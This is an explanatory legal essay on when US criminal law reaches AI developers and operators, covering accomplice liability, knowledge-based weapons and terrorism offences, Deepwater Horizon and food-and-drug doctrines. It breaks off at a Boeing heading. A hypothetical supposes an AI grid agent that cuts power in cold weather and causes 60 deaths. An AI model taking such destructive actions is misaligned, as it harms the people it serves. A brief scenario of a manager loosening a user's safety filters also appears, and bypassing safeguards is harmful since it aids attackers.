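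In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn. The Court thought Congress had not meant the statute to cover a local assault like this one, but that reasoning would not exclude a mass poisoning.

If the police caught a lone user early, prosecutors could not charge conspiracy, because that offence requires an agreement between at least two people and a model is not a person. Prosecutors would have to prove an attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the crime, or show that the user had already begun to develop or acquire the weapon. Somebody who has only asked a chatbot questions may not have done either.

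An attacker who uses a model to shut down hospital computers would instead face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The charge of intentionally causing damage under § 1030(a)(5)(A) fits this attacker well, though it fails against a developer whose agents escape.

### What an accomplice must intend

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime is punishable as if he had committed it himself. The leading modern case on what this requires, *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), began with a marijuana sale in which a buyer ran off with the drugs and someone on the sellers' side opened fire. Witnesses disagreed about whether the shooter was Justus Rosemond. Prosecutors therefore argued that even if he had not fired, he had aided the crime of using a gun in a drug deal.

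The Supreme Court held that an accomplice must take an affirmative act to further the offence and must intend to facilitate it. The act can be minor and need only help with part of the crime, so taking part in the drug sale met that requirement. The intent must cover the whole crime, so Rosemond had to know about the gun early enough to walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this.

An active participant who knows the plan in advance has the necessary intent, even if he would have preferred a different plan. But the Court expressly left open what would prove intent in someone who only "incidentally" facilitates a crime. Its example, in a footnote to the opinion on FindLaw, was a gun store owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". A developer whose customer is planning a massacre is much more like the store owner than Rosemond.

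### Companies that knew about their customers' crimes

Three later decisions, all unanimous in their result, make it hard to convict the store owner. The first arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding terrorism, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms.

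In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the claim, although the statute required only "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court read those words in light of the older law of aiding and abetting, which requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user. The family mainly complained of a failure to act ("passive nonfeasance") and identified no legal duty to remove customers who used the service for illicit purposes.

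Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a similar argument by Mexico against seven American gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that they kept supplying dealers whom they knew to be selling to traffickers, and that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. A federal law bars most such suits unless the manufacturer itself broke a gun law, so the Court had to decide whether the manufacturers were accomplices under criminal law. It held that Mexico had alleged indifference rather than assistance. A merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

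The same opinion describes a supplier that did break the law. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician used 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, the doctor was buying at least 300 times the usual amount. The pharmacy offered him special discounts, pressed him to buy more and continued after law enforcement had warned it. The quantity showed that the pharmacy knew what the doctor was doing, and it was helping him through its sales methods.

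The third decision, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, came in March 2026 and concerned pirated music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable, because contributory liability requires a provider to induce the infringement or offer a service tailored to it.

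*Cox* is the closest of the three to a case involving a flagged AI account, since the notices concerned particular subscribers and the company kept serving them. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to protect AI companies from some copyright claims over what their users do (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). But the ruling interprets judge-made copyright law and does not control a criminal statute with its own wording. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly excluded other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

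A prosecutor could argue that an AI model is a different kind of product from Twitter. Twitter carried posts that ISIS supporters had written, and the family did not allege that anyone had used it to plan the nightclub attack. A model that answers a poisoner's questions produces the help itself, for that particular attack. This is a good answer to the claim that the developer merely stood by, but it does not show what anyone at the company intended. If the model gives a chemistry teacher the same answers, a jury can infer little from them about whether the developer wanted to help the poisoner.

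### Why Backpage's managers were convicted and FedEx was not

Two prosecutions give examples of evidence of purpose. In both, a company sold a service to people who were breaking the law, and the government said the company knew they were.

Backpage was the classified advertising site that the department seized in 2018. Prosecutors charged its managers under the Travel Act, which required proof that they intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. This made them principals rather than accomplices, but the intent is similar. Just Security lists the main evidence in the indictment:

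- Staff edited advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money, and then published them.
- They coached advertisers on how to reword their advertisements to get past the site's own moderation.
- The company capped the number of alerts it sent to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.
- It pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, and used offshore contractors to create advertisements.

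Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its sales and marketing director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted two more executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of Travel Act offences, but convicted the co-founder, Michael Lacey, of only one money-laundering count. It acquitted two less senior managers of all charges. So even at Backpage, working for a business that profited from crime did not automatically make someone guilty of promoting it.

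FedEx was indicted in 2014 for distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. The company had shipped pills for online pharmacies that sold them without a valid prescription to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. According to the indictment, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Food and Drug Administration and members of Congress had all told FedEx that this was illegal. It allegedly kept some of these customers even after learning that pharmacy owners had been arrested or convicted.

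FedEx's competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial before Judge Charles Breyer, without a jury. Breyer reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. He asked to hear from two DEA agents who had been in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explanation.

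Just Security identifies three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases. Backpage gave detailed help with the crime itself, while FedEx only carried parcels. Backpage's coaching was useful only to people selling something illegal, whereas FedEx gave pharmacies the same service as everyone else. Backpage also built its business around the illegal trade, which was a small part of FedEx's business.

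If the indictment was accurate, FedEx had received many warnings from the government itself, so warnings were not the difference between the two companies. The warnings could prove what FedEx knew, but prosecutors also had to show that it had done something for the pharmacies because the pharmacies were criminal. The case is a weak precedent because the government withdrew it before the judge could rule. The UPS settlement shows that such a charge can cost a company a lot of money even when the government might have lost at trial.

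An AI developer would be acting as Backpage did if it turned off a safety filter for a customer who wants help with a weapon, or taught users to word dangerous requests so that the filter misses them. Selling a model with few restrictions would be weaker evidence of a criminal purpose, because many people want such a model for lawful reasons. In the gun case, the Supreme Court refused to infer a criminal purpose from designs that cartels liked but ordinary buyers also wanted.

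### Offences that require only knowledge

Just Security correctly concludes that a developer could be convicted as an accomplice only in narrow circumstances, but prosecutors do not have to use the general accomplice statute. Congress has written several offences for people who help with weapons or terrorism, and some of them apply to a helper who knew about the plan without wanting it to succeed.

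One relevant law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Congress passed it in 1999, after several years of debate prompted by the Oklahoma City bombing and the bomb recipes circulating online at the time. It creates two offences, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The first is distributing such information with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving it to a person "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime.

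The words "such person" require knowledge of what a particular recipient intends. An earlier Senate version would have covered anyone who knew that the information would be used for a crime, no matter by whom. The Justice Department recommended the narrower test and Congress adopted it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that is certain one of its million users will build a bomb, but does not know which one, would fail that test.

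The usual definition of a "crime of violence" had two parts, but the Supreme Court struck down the broader one as too vague in 2018. The remaining part requires the use, attempted use or threat of physical force. Storing a pathogen may not qualify, so prosecutors would probably have to link the information to a planned attack.

The second is 18 U.S.C. § 2339A, on material support for terrorism. It punishes anyone who provides support or resources "knowing or intending that they are to be used in preparation for" or in carrying out any of a long list of crimes, including all three weapons offences in the table. Support includes "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", and the definition specifically mentions training and expert advice. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies. The attacker does not have to belong to a terrorist group. A related offence, § 2339B,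 applies to anyone who knowingly supports a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist, if the supporter knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism.

On its wording, § 2339A seems to be the best charge against a developer that knew what a particular user was planning, because access to a model is a service and tailored technical answers look a lot like expert advice. The clauses on assisting others in the weapons statutes are also promising, but they differ in whom they cover. § 229 makes it a crime to knowingly assist "any person" with a chemical weapon, while the clause in § 175 mentions only states and organisations, so it would not cover help for someone working alone.

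The main legal risk for prosecutors comes from *Taamneh*, where the Court required culpable participation even though the statute also said "knowingly". Defence lawyers would ask for the same reading of "assist" in § 229. That argument would be harder to make about § 842(p) and § 2339A, because neither uses "aids and abets", the phrase that led the Court to apply the older common law. In *Cox*, the Court observed that Congress ordinarily creates liability for other people's wrongs expressly, and Congress has done so in both of these statutes.

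The prosecution of Roman Storm suggests what difference a knowledge offence makes. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Prosecutors said the service had laundered more than $1 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Manhattan convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

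On that count, the government argued that the business moved money that Storm knew came from crime. Despite the name of the offence, its case did not depend on a missing licence. The one charge that succeeded at trial therefore relied on what the maker of a tool knew about its users. Nobody can be sure why jurors disagreed on the other counts, and in September 2025 Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

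Later in August 2025, Galeotti, of the Criminal Division, told a digital-assets audience that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He added that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and said the same of contributing to an open-source project. These remarks describe how the department chooses its cases, which another administration could change. They do not change the elements of § 2339A.

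### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. It would not protect a developer from a federal criminal charge, because subsection (e)(1) preserves the enforcement of several named laws and "any other Federal criminal statute". Backpage had used Section 230 to defeat civil suits, but the law did not prevent the federal convictions.

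Section 230 can block state prosecutions that are inconsistent with it, which could matter if a state charged a developer with manslaughter. But it covers only information that someone else provided, and a model composes its own answers. A developer would have to argue that the answer came from the user or the training data. That argument seems weak when the user asked for something he did not know.

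The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Instructions for an attack next month would not meet that standard. In its 1997 report to Congress, the Justice Department accepted that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if it is dangerous.

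Courts have treated instruction for a specific crime differently. Federal appeals courts have upheld convictions for teaching a group to make bombs for an expected riot, and rejected a free-speech defence from a man who gave someone instructions for making illegal drugs. The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a civil suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, whose instructions a murderer had followed. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher.

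*Paladin* is of limited use against AI companies because the publisher made an unusual concession. For the purposes of the case, it accepted that it "intended to attract and assist criminals" and knew they would use the book to plan murders. No AI developer is likely to concede anything similar about a general-purpose model. The decision would help prosecutors most where staff knew what a particular user planned and the model kept giving him instructions. A case based on publishing a model, or on answering questions for the general public, would face a much stronger free-speech defence.

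### One attack and three developers

Suppose a man spends six weeks asking a chatbot for help with a chemical attack on a railway station. The model answers enough of his questions to be useful, and he kills 40 people. Prosecutors can charge him under §§ 229 and 2332a, both of which allow a death sentence. Their options against the developer depend on what its staff knew before the attack.

Suppose the developer had no warning. It tested the model for this kind of misuse, and its filters caught nearly every attempt. The man's questions looked like ordinary chemistry, and no one at the company saw them. Prosecutors have no federal charge to bring against the company, because the accomplice statute and the knowledge offences both require knowledge, and nobody there knew of the plan. If the tests were sloppy, the company may have been negligent, which is a matter for civil suits.

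**A general warning.** Two months before the attack, an outside laboratory tells the developer that its filters are easy to bypass. An internal memo says some users are "almost certainly" trying to make weapons. Fixing the filters would delay a product, so the head of safety decides to wait.

That may well be reckless, and a state prosecutor could consider reckless homicide or manslaughter, though Ford's acquittal over the Pinto suggests such a case is hard to win. The federal charges still fail because the head of safety knew only that somebody might attempt an attack. Section 842(p) requires knowledge of what "such person" intends, and § 2339A requires knowing that the support is for a listed crime. She is in much the same position as the gun manufacturers, who knew that some unidentified dealers were breaking the law.

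Willful blindness could substitute for knowledge only if she believed that a particular user was very probably preparing an attack and deliberately avoided checking. This gives developers a reason not to monitor their users, since a company that reviews conversations may acquire the knowledge that makes it guilty. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download may never learn who uses it.

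**A flagged account.** This time a monitoring tool flags the man's conversations in the fifth week. Two reviewers read messages in which he names the station, says he wants to kill commuters and asks for help with the next step. They write that he appears to mean it and recommend closing the account. Their manager agrees that the man is serious but leaves the account open because he wants to keep the revenue from the man's expensive business plan until the end of the quarter. The model helps the man for nine more days.

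Prosecutors could now charge the manager under § 2339A, since he kept providing a service that he knew the man was using to prepare a chemical attack. They could add § 229 for knowingly assisting him and § 842(p) for distributing the instructions. They could charge the company too, without combining what different employees knew, because the manager knew the plan himself and acted partly for the company's benefit.

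The defence would argue that leaving an account open is an omission, and that the court in *Taamneh* found no duty to remove customers. The better argument is that the company was still acting, because its model kept producing new answers for the man every day. But no court has applied these statutes to a developer in this position, and a judge might hesitate to find that the manager "provided" or "distributed" automated answers.

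Prosecutors would also need to show that the model helped the man prepare in the last nine days, because the five weeks of help before the flag, when nobody knew about the plan, do not count. And they would have to prove that the manager believed the threat. Reviewers at a large developer may see many violent fantasies, and a manager who thought this was probably another one would be reckless at most.

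An ordinary aiding and abetting charge would remain the weakest of the four. The manager wanted the subscription fee and was indifferent to the attack, which puts him in the position of the gun-store owner in *Rosemond*. The charge would be much stronger if the manager had told an engineer to loosen the user's filters so that the user would stop complaining about refusals.

If the manager had closed the account and told nobody, he would probably have committed no federal crime, even if the man had finished his preparations elsewhere and carried out the attack. The federal offence of concealing a felony, 18 U.S.C. § 4, applies only when somebody has already committed a felony, and it requires active concealment as well as silence. A user who has started to make a chemical weapon has already committed a felony under § 229, but a manager who only failed to call the police would still not violate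 § 4.

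## Deaths from a technical failure: the Deepwater Horizon prosecutions

Carelessness was not enough to convict a developer in the hacking and weapons cases, but Congress has made neglect a crime in a few settings. The Justice Department relied on two such laws after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven men died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP pleaded guilty and paid $4 billion, but nobody went to prison.

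BP was drilling the Macondo well, about 48 miles off Louisiana, from a rig it had chartered from Transocean. On the day of the explosion, the crew was sealing the well with cement so that another vessel could extract the oil later. To check the seal, they ran a "negative pressure test", in which rising pressure or flowing fluid means that oil and gas may be leaking into the well. BP's two supervisors on board, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, were responsible for the test, and the well blew out within hours of it. According to their indictment, they saw abnormal readings, accepted a "nonsensical explanation" for them and declared the test a success without phoning the engineers on shore.

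### BP's guilty plea, count by count

BP admitted that the two supervisors had negligently caused the deaths and the spill. The charges and fines below come from the U.S. Department of Justice and BP's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013).

| Count | Crime | Mental state | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Seaman's manslaughter, 18 U.S.C. § 1115 (felony) | Negligence | $5.5 million, or $500,000 per death |
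| 12 | Discharging oil, Clean Water Act (misdemeanour) | Negligence | $1.15 billion |
| 13 | Killing migratory birds, Migratory Bird Treaty Act (misdemeanour) | None | $100 million |
| 14 | Obstructing Congress, 18 U.S.C. § 1505 (felony) | Intent | $500,000 |

BP's fines came to $1.256 billion. The company also agreed to pay $2.394 billion to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation to restore the Gulf coast and $350 million to the National Academy of Sciences for work on preventing and responding to spills, which brings the total to $4 billion. Judge Sarah Vance accepted the plea on 29 January 2013. She put the company on probation for five years, the longest term the law allows, and required it to hire a safety monitor, an ethics monitor and an independent auditor.

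Count 14 concerned what BP did after the explosion. BP had told a House subcommittee that its best estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day. A group of government and independent scientists later estimated the leak at more than 60,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*.

The fines for the eleven deaths made up less than half of one percent of the total fines, and were about an eighteenth of BP's fine for harming birds. They were this small because the department applied the rule allowing a fine of twice the financial loss only to the two environmental counts, and used the ordinary maximum of $500,000 for each death.

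Without that rule, the most a court could have fined BP on all fourteen counts was:

- deaths: 11 × $500,000 = $5.5 million
- oil: 87 days × $25,000 = $2.175 million
- birds: $15,000
- obstruction: $500,000

That is $8.19 million, less than one percent of the fine BP agreed to. The department told Judge Vance that a fine this low was a real risk at trial. BP could have argued that calculating the losses would unduly complicate sentencing, or that a jury had to find them beyond a reasonable doubt. BP gave up both arguments in its plea, conceding that the fine was lawful and waiving any trial on the amount. The $4 billion is therefore what BP was willing to pay to settle, and an AI developer that fought its case might owe far less.

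### The civil penalties

The government got more money from its civil suit. At the time, the Clean Water Act allowed civil penalties of up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence, a much more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness. In September 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent.

He then had to decide how much oil had spilled. The EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* page says four million barrels left the well. BP captured about 810,000 barrels before they reached the sea, so the penalty applied to 3.19 million. The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion.

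In an October 2015 settlement, BP agreed to pay a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion plus interest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* values the whole agreement at $20.8 billion, most of it for damage to natural resources and the economic losses of state and local governments. Transocean paid $1 billion in civil penalties and another $400 million after pleading guilty to a Clean Water Act crime.

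### A manslaughter law written for steamboats

Section 1115 is unusual because any degree of negligence is enough for a conviction, with a maximum of ten years in prison. It covers three groups of people:

- "every captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed on" a vessel whose negligence kills someone
- owners, charterers, inspectors and public officers whose neglect or misconduct does so
- executives of a company that owns or charters a vessel, if they are in charge of running it and "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the neglect

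Congress passed the original version in 1838, when boiler explosions and collisions were killing hundreds of steamboat passengers and crew. It extended the law to company executives in 1905, after a fire on the excursion steamer *General Slocum* killed about a thousand people in New York. So Congress has made careless killing a federal crime in response to a dangerous new technology, but only for ships.

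Kaluza and Vidrine each faced eleven counts under § 1115. They argued that they were not among the people it covers, and the trial judge agreed and dismissed the counts. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2015), in *United States of America v. Robert Kaluza; Donald Vidrine*, held that the law did not cover the supervisors. The government had argued that it applied to every "other person employed on" a vessel, and that this included the supervisors because they were employed on the rig, which everyone accepted was a vessel. But if those words included everybody on board, Congress would not have needed to mention captains, engineers and pilots. Higginbotham therefore applied the standard rule that general words following a list of specific ones cover only things of the same kind. Captains,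 engineers and pilots all help a ship work as a means of transport, whereas the supervisors were in charge of drilling a well.

The government replied that the shared feature could equally be responsibility for safety on board. The court thought this too broad, since it would include an armed guard hired to fight off pirates. The government also noted that the Senate had removed the word "navigating" from a draft of the 1838 law, which is decent evidence that Congress wanted it to cover more than navigation. The judges answered that their reading also covered maintenance and other marine work. They accepted that the government's arguments had some force, but the rule of lenity required them to resolve the remaining doubt in the defendants' favour.

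The same court narrowed another offshore law two years later. After an explosion on an oil platform killed three people in 2012, prosecutors charged contractors with breaking offshore safety regulations. In *United States v. Moss*, the court upheld the dismissal of those charges. Katten (2017), a law firm, called the ruling a significant restriction on the regulator's power over contractors. A company that supplies AI to a regulated business could benefit from a similar gap if the rules bind only the business.

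### What happened to the individuals

After the appeal, the supervisors still faced charges under § 1112, the general manslaughter statute, which requires something close to gross negligence. Prosecutors dropped these charges in December 2015. According to a department spokesman in AP's *BP supervisor pleads guilty to misdemeanor in 2010 oil spill*, testimony from the civil trials had helped convince prosecutors that the charges could not stand.

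Vidrine pleaded guilty to a Clean Water Act misdemeanour and received ten months of probation, 100 hours of community service and a $50,000 restitution order. Kaluza went to trial on the same charge. His lawyer said Kaluza had finished his shift and was not the one who misread the test. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

Prosecutors charged three other people for their conduct after the explosion. ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case* reports the outcomes. BP had admitted obstructing Congress through David Rainey, one of its executives, but the obstruction charge against Rainey himself was dismissed and he was acquitted of the rest. A BP engineer and a manager at the contractor Halliburton pleaded guilty to lesser offences involving deleted messages and destroyed evidence.

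BP had thus admitted to manslaughter and obstruction based on the conduct of three employees, none of whom was convicted of either crime. The charge under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act has also become doubtful, because the Fifth Circuit held in a 2015 case against the refiner Citgo that the Act covers only deliberate acts against birds.

These later decisions did not cancel BP's plea. The manslaughter counts might have survived a challenge, because § 1115 separately covers charterers and BP had chartered the rig. But a large company may plead guilty to end a case even when the legal theory is doubtful, so the plea is weak evidence of what prosecutors could prove against a company that fought the charges. The charge that held up best was negligently discharging oil, which does not require a death.

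David Uhlmann, who once led the department's environmental crimes section, said that the real responsibility lay with senior managers who had encouraged risk-taking. Such managers are hard to convict under Section 1115 because it requires that an executive acted knowingly and willfully, whereas a captain can be convicted for carelessness.

### Where the general manslaughter law applies

Section 1112 covers anyone, whether or not a ship is involved, who kills by doing a lawful but dangerous act "without due caution and circumspection". The maximum sentence for such an involuntary killing is eight years. But the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* limits the punishment to killings in special federal territory.

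The U.S. Code's *Special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States defined* lists the places this jurisdiction covers. They include the high seas, American ships and aircraft outside any state's jurisdiction, federal land where the national government has jurisdiction, registered spacecraft in flight, and islands with guano deposits. The list does not include ordinary homes, offices or city streets.

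Congress limited federal jurisdiction over killings because states already punish killings within their borders. Even the Deepwater Horizon was a difficult case, since it was a foreign-registered vessel in international waters. Prosecutors relied on a separate law that extends federal law to equipment attached to the seabed for oil exploration. The trial judge accepted this argument, and the Fifth Circuit did not rule on it.

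The location of a disaster affects which federal charges are available. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, four more than died on the rig. Neither federal manslaughter law applied because the refinery stood on ordinary land in Texas. A BP subsidiary instead pleaded guilty to a Clean Air Act crime and paid a $50 million fine.

### What states can try: the Pinto and Tempe cases

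State homicide laws apply almost anywhere in a state and to almost any kind of product, but two cases against technology makers suggest why these laws are still hard to use.

The Pinto case began in August 1978, when a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana and the three teenagers in the Pinto died. A local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, charged Ford with reckless homicide. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000.

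Ford's acquittal partly reflects the high bar for criminal recklessness, as Just Security suggests, but the prosecution also faced obstacles specific to the case. Indiana's law was newer than the car, so the prosecution had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or fix their cars during the 41 days before the crash, not just in designing a dangerous car. The judge kept out many of Ford's internal documents about earlier models. Ford also argued that the Pinto had been standing still when the van hit it at about 50 miles an hour, and that other small cars would have burned too. A prosecutor might have done better with a law already in force and all the documents.

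In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later the county attorney handling the case decided not to charge Uber. The backup driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Eight months after the decision on Uber, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published its findings. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The board still named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

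Those choices would have given a prosecutor some basis to argue that Uber was reckless. Uber would have answered that it had put a human in the car to catch such failures. AI companies that keep a person "in the loop" could make the same defence, and that person may then be the easiest to charge.

### Executives who did not know

Food and drug law is the main area where federal prosecutors can convict an executive without proving even negligence. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a misdemeanour to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" products, broadly meaning those that are contaminated, badly made or wrongly labelled. The usual maximum sentence is one year in prison. The Supreme Court developed the rule for executives, known as the responsible-officer doctrine, in two cases.

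In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a Buffalo company bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label, and some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted the company's president, Joseph Dotterweich, although nobody showed that he had personally taken part in shipping them. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4. It reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, so Congress could place the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

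*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to the head of a large business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff and learned that a local vice president was dealing with the problem, but a later inspection found more signs of rodents. A jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250.

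The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. It held that prosecutors must prove the executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and failed to do so. An executive who was "powerless" to prevent the violation has a defence. Delegating the job did not make Park powerless, especially after an earlier infestation at another warehouse had shown him that his system was unreliable.

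Prison sentences are rarer and more controversial. In 2010 about 56,000 people fell ill with salmonella from eggs produced by Quality Egg, an Iowa company. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who ran its operations, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

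In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The judges disagreed over whether the DeCosters were being punished for their own failings or for their employees'. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that they were liable for failing to prevent a problem they had the power to prevent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but stressed that the trial judge had found them negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he thought imprisonment without proof of a guilty mind was unconstitutional. Because Gruender's vote was decisive, the case supports jailing executives more strongly when they were negligent.

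### Which AI products this covers

The same law covers medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. By mid-2025, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, many of which read medical scans. Congress excluded some software, including billing systems, general wellness apps and certain tools that suggest treatments to doctors and let them check the reasoning behind the suggestions.

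Suppose a company sells an AI system that sets insulin doses. Its engineers release an update without the testing that manufacturing rules require, and several patients die of overdoses. Skipping the required testing makes the device adulterated. The head of quality could be guilty of the misdemeanour even if she had not heard about the update, because she had the authority to stop it. If an engineer had secretly bypassed the controls she had set up, she could argue that she was powerless to prevent the release.

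A general-purpose chatbot that recommended the same fatal dose would probably not be a medical device, because its maker does not sell it for medical use. The law also covers food and drugs that a company makes with the help of AI, because a violation then depends on the state of the product.

Prosecutors can't extend strict liability to other AI systems by pointing out that those systems are dangerous. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took old bomb casings from an Air Force range, thinking the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction for converting government property. It held that when Congress writes a traditional crime such as theft into a statute, courts should assume the crime requires a guilty mind even if the statute doesn't mention one.

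*Staples v. United States* (1994) is closer to AI because it concerned a dangerous product with many lawful uses. Harold Staples owned an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said he had not known it could fire that way, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he did. The Court reasoned that millions of Americans lawfully own guns, so owning one does not in itself give a person reason to expect strict regulation, and that the ten-year maximum sentence was too severe for a crime that required no guilty mind. Both reasons would apply if prosecutors tried to treat a serious felony as a strict liability offence in a case against a developer of general-purpose AI.

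Congress can make executives in other fields responsible by saying so in the statute. The Clean Water Act includes "any responsible corporate officer" among the people who can be held criminally liable under it. However, prosecutors charged nobody above the rig's supervisors with causing the Gulf spill.

### An AI agent that blacks out three states

Suppose a utility plans to give an AI agent control of the power grid in parts of Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. In tests, the agent sometimes cut power to whole districts in cold weather to protect equipment. The head of operations reads the test report and starts using the agent anyway, because a delay would be expensive.

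During a cold spell in January, the agent blacks out several districts for two days, and 60 people die. Two of them die in housing on an army base in Kentucky, on land under federal jurisdiction. Pumps also fail at one of the utility's power stations, and fuel oil spills into the Ohio River.

| Law | Could prosecutors use it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| § 1112, manslaughter | Possibly, for the two deaths on the base | The other 58 people died outside special federal territory |
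| § 1115, deaths on vessels | No | The deaths had nothing to do with a vessel |
| Clean Water Act | Yes, for the oil | Negligence is enough, but the crime is the spill |
| Food and drug law | No | Grid software is not a food, drug or medical device |
| Federal Power Act | Probably not | The crime requires a willful and knowing violation, though regulators could seek civil penalties for breaking reliability rules |
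| State homicide laws | Yes | Each state can try the deaths within its borders |

The § 1112 charge would be the most serious federal charge. The head of operations knew about the danger and ignored it, which should satisfy the mental state requirement. Her lawyers would argue that she made her decision in an office in Ohio and did nothing on federal land. Prosecutors would reply that the killing took place where the victims froze. The prosecutors' argument seems stronger, but nobody has tested it in a case like this.

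The Clean Water Act charge would be the easiest to prove. It carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, and the fine could reach twice the losses from the spill. If the spill cost $20 million and the blackout cost $5 billion, the maximum fine under that rule would be $40 million, because the spill did not cause the blackout losses.

State prosecutors would therefore have to prosecute nearly all the deaths, possibly in three separate trials. Ohio and Indiana both punish reckless homicide, and the test report is good evidence that she knew of the risk. Kentucky could charge her with second-degree manslaughter, which has a similar standard.

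The states would differ more if she had never opened the report. She would then be negligent at most, which is not enough for reckless homicide in Ohio or Indiana. Kentucky's reckless homicide law, however, defines "recklessly" as failing to notice a serious risk, if the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. She might therefore be guilty of reckless homicide in Kentucky but not in the other two states.

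The agent's developer would be harder to charge than the utility because it had tested the system and reported the problem. If the developer had hidden the test results to win the contract, federal prosecutors could charge it with fraud without having to prove that it had caused any deaths.

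## False statements about safety: the Boeing 737 MAX case

The Justice Department took this route against Boeing after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about a piece of software, but never charged anyone with causing the 346 deaths.

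### What Boeing's pilots hid

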